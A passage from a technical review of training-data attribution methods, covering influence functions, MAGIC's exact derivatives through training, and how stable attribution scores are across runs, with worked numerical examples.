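where $L$ is the average training loss and $\eta_t$ the step size. Write $r_t$ for the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $e$ at $e=0$. Differentiating both sides gives

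$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t - \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t).$$

If the run settles at a minimum, $r_t$ stops changing when $H r = -g_i$. If $H$ is invertible, then $r = -H^{-1}g_i$, which is the familiar influence function. This holds at whichever minimum the run reaches, even if there are others.

For example, if we fit the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 9, the influence function for the 9 is 6. If we start at the fitted mean with a step size of 0.1, $r_t$ approaches this value, reaching 3.9 after ten steps and 5.97 after 50.

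Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove the result for random batches, with other conditions in place of convexity. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, the run must reach a minimum quickly enough once it is nearby, and the gradient of $z_i$ must have no component in the flat directions of the loss. Even then, the full derivative can include movement along flat directions that depends on the history of the run, which the influence function omits. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90% late in training. The theorem still does not cover networks whose training is stopped early.

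A second result assumes that trained networks follow a Boltzmann distribution, which strongly favours parameters with a low loss. If we shift each network slightly to imitate training without $z_i$, the influence function again gives the best shift in the limit. This suggests that we can train several networks, shift each by its own influence estimate, and treat the results as a sample of retrained networks. However, small shifts can't represent a removal that sends some runs to a different solution.

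Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". On this view, a low correlation with one retrained network doesn't show that influence functions are wrong, because the effect of one example is tiny compared with the differences between runs. Noise explains some of the failures, but probably not all. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation even between averages over ten seeds, although ten may be too few to be sure. Bae and colleagues also found that starting from trained parameters gives different results from starting from scratch, and averaging over seeds would not remove a consistent difference like that.

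### Explaining one particular run

When someone asks why a particular deployed model gave a harmful answer, it may not matter what other training runs would have produced. An example that caused the answer in this run still explains it, even if a different seed would have made another example responsible. An ordinary influence function describes how one trained network responds to extra weight on an example. Two networks can respond differently, so a change in the scores between seeds doesn't prove that either set is wrong.

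Ilyas and Engstrom built MAGIC in 2025 to answer such questions. It fixes the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that the weights given to the training examples fully determine the final model. It then differentiates the test loss backwards through every training step. This gives the exact derivative for that run without using an inverse Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

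One backward pass takes about as much compute as training and covers only one prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed when there are many predictions to explain. A single pass can compute the scores for a weighted sum of test losses, so the method runs a limited number of these passes and reconstructs each prediction's scores from them.

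For example, suppose that two training examples have scores of 2 and 1 for one prediction and 4 and 2 for another. A pass for the sum of the two losses gives 6 and 3. Both sets of scores are multiples of this result, so the method can recover them exactly by using a forward pass to find the right multiples. If the scores were 1 and 0 for one prediction and 0 and 1 for the other, the sum would be 1 and 1, and the method would estimate 0.5 and 0.5 for both. How much computation the method saves therefore depends on how similar the predictions' influences are. Chen and colleagues report better results than existing alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

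An exact derivative can still poorly predict the effect of removing data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained on web text and arithmetic problems. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with the smaller model, the derivative grew by at least 0.4% per step as the calculation moved backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

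Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued the larger model from four checkpoints for 100 steps each and scored only the text from those steps. They then removed random sets of 1% of the text blocks and repeated the same steps in the same order. The LDS was 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the fourth. A plain gradient product reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two checkpoints of that model where they tried it. For the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, though they couldn't fully separate the effects of length and batch size.

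These accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues compared four short runs that used the same text blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping. The rank correlations between the runs' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and runs with different seeds agreed no better. The examples' effects seem to change from run to run. Numerical error is an unlikely explanation, since scores of this kind closely predicted the results of retraining within their own runs.

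The kind of text that mattered was much more repeatable. Worked arithmetic examples and single arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and this pattern persisted across runs. But they were about equally common among the most harmful 5%, so these blocks had large effects in both directions. To test whether each kind of text helped overall, Lee and colleagues deleted it and trained for eight epochs. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems after random deletions, 126 without the single facts, and none without the worked examples. The worked examples used the same format as the test, which probably explains part of their effect.

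An investigator with a complete record of a run can use a score like MAGIC's to identify the blocks that affected a prediction over a short stretch. The score is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the model learned from its data. If shuffling the same data would have made different blocks responsible, the content of those blocks explains little. A statement about a whole kind of text, supported by deletion experiments, is more useful to that person.

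### Relative and second-order scores

None of these studies measured whether RelatIF rankings or second-order scores repeat between runs. The closest method to RelatIF with such results is gradient cosine, which also divides by the length of the training gradient. K and Søgaard's results allow six comparisons between gradient cosine and the plain gradient product, one for each of three sources of chance on each of two data sets. In all six, the cosine scores had a higher Pearson correlation between runs, but their top tenths overlapped less. If RelatIF behaves the same way, its scores would look more stable, but its lists of explanatory examples would change more.

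There are good reasons to expect effects in both directions. The logarithm of an $\ell$-RelatIF score is the logarithm of the influence minus half the logarithm of the self-influence $S$. For one example, its variance across runs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log|R_\ell|) = \operatorname{Var}(\log|I|) + \tfrac{1}{4}\operatorname{Var}(\log S) - \operatorname{Cov}(\log|I|, \log S).$$

If an example's gradient points in the same direction in two runs but is ten times as long in one of them, its influence in that run is ten times as large and its self-influence a hundred times as large. The relative score divides influence by the square root of self-influence, so it is unchanged. The division removes noise from differences in gradient length, which could be an important advantage for examples that the network fits well in some runs and badly in others.

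Errors that affect only the denominator have the opposite effect. If 1,000 examples all have a true relative score of 1, and numerical error halves the denominators of a random 1% of them in each run, those ten examples get scores of 2 and fill the top ten. A different ten come top in the next run, so the overlap is close to zero even though 98% of the scores haven't changed. Well-fitted examples are most at risk because their gradients are short. Setting a minimum for the denominator would reduce the problem, but it would also bring gradient length back into the ranking.

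RelatIF also keeps the inverse Hessian, which gradient cosine leaves out. Evidence is mixed on how much instability the inverse Hessian causes. K and Søgaard found that adding it to a gradient product reduced the rank correlation on MNIST from 0.66 to 0.01, and that small changes in damping altered the scores considerably. Nguyen and colleagues found that gradient products with and without the inverse Hessian were about equally stable and that their scores agreed closely. Heavy damping could explain the difference, since it makes an influence function close to a gradient product. $\theta$-RelatIF is probably less stable than $\ell$-RelatIF because its denominator gives more weight to flat directions, where the inverse is least reliable.

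Second-order scores use the inverse Hessian more than once, so errors in it compound. If the inverse is 10% too large in the relevant direction, the first-order estimate is also 10% too large. In the second-order correction, the term with the removed example's curvature uses the inverse twice and is 21% too large, and the term with the third derivative uses it three times and is 33% too large. These errors matter most for groups and for examples with high leverage, where the correction is large. Even a perfect correction would apply only near one run's minimum, so it would not make the rankings from different runs match.
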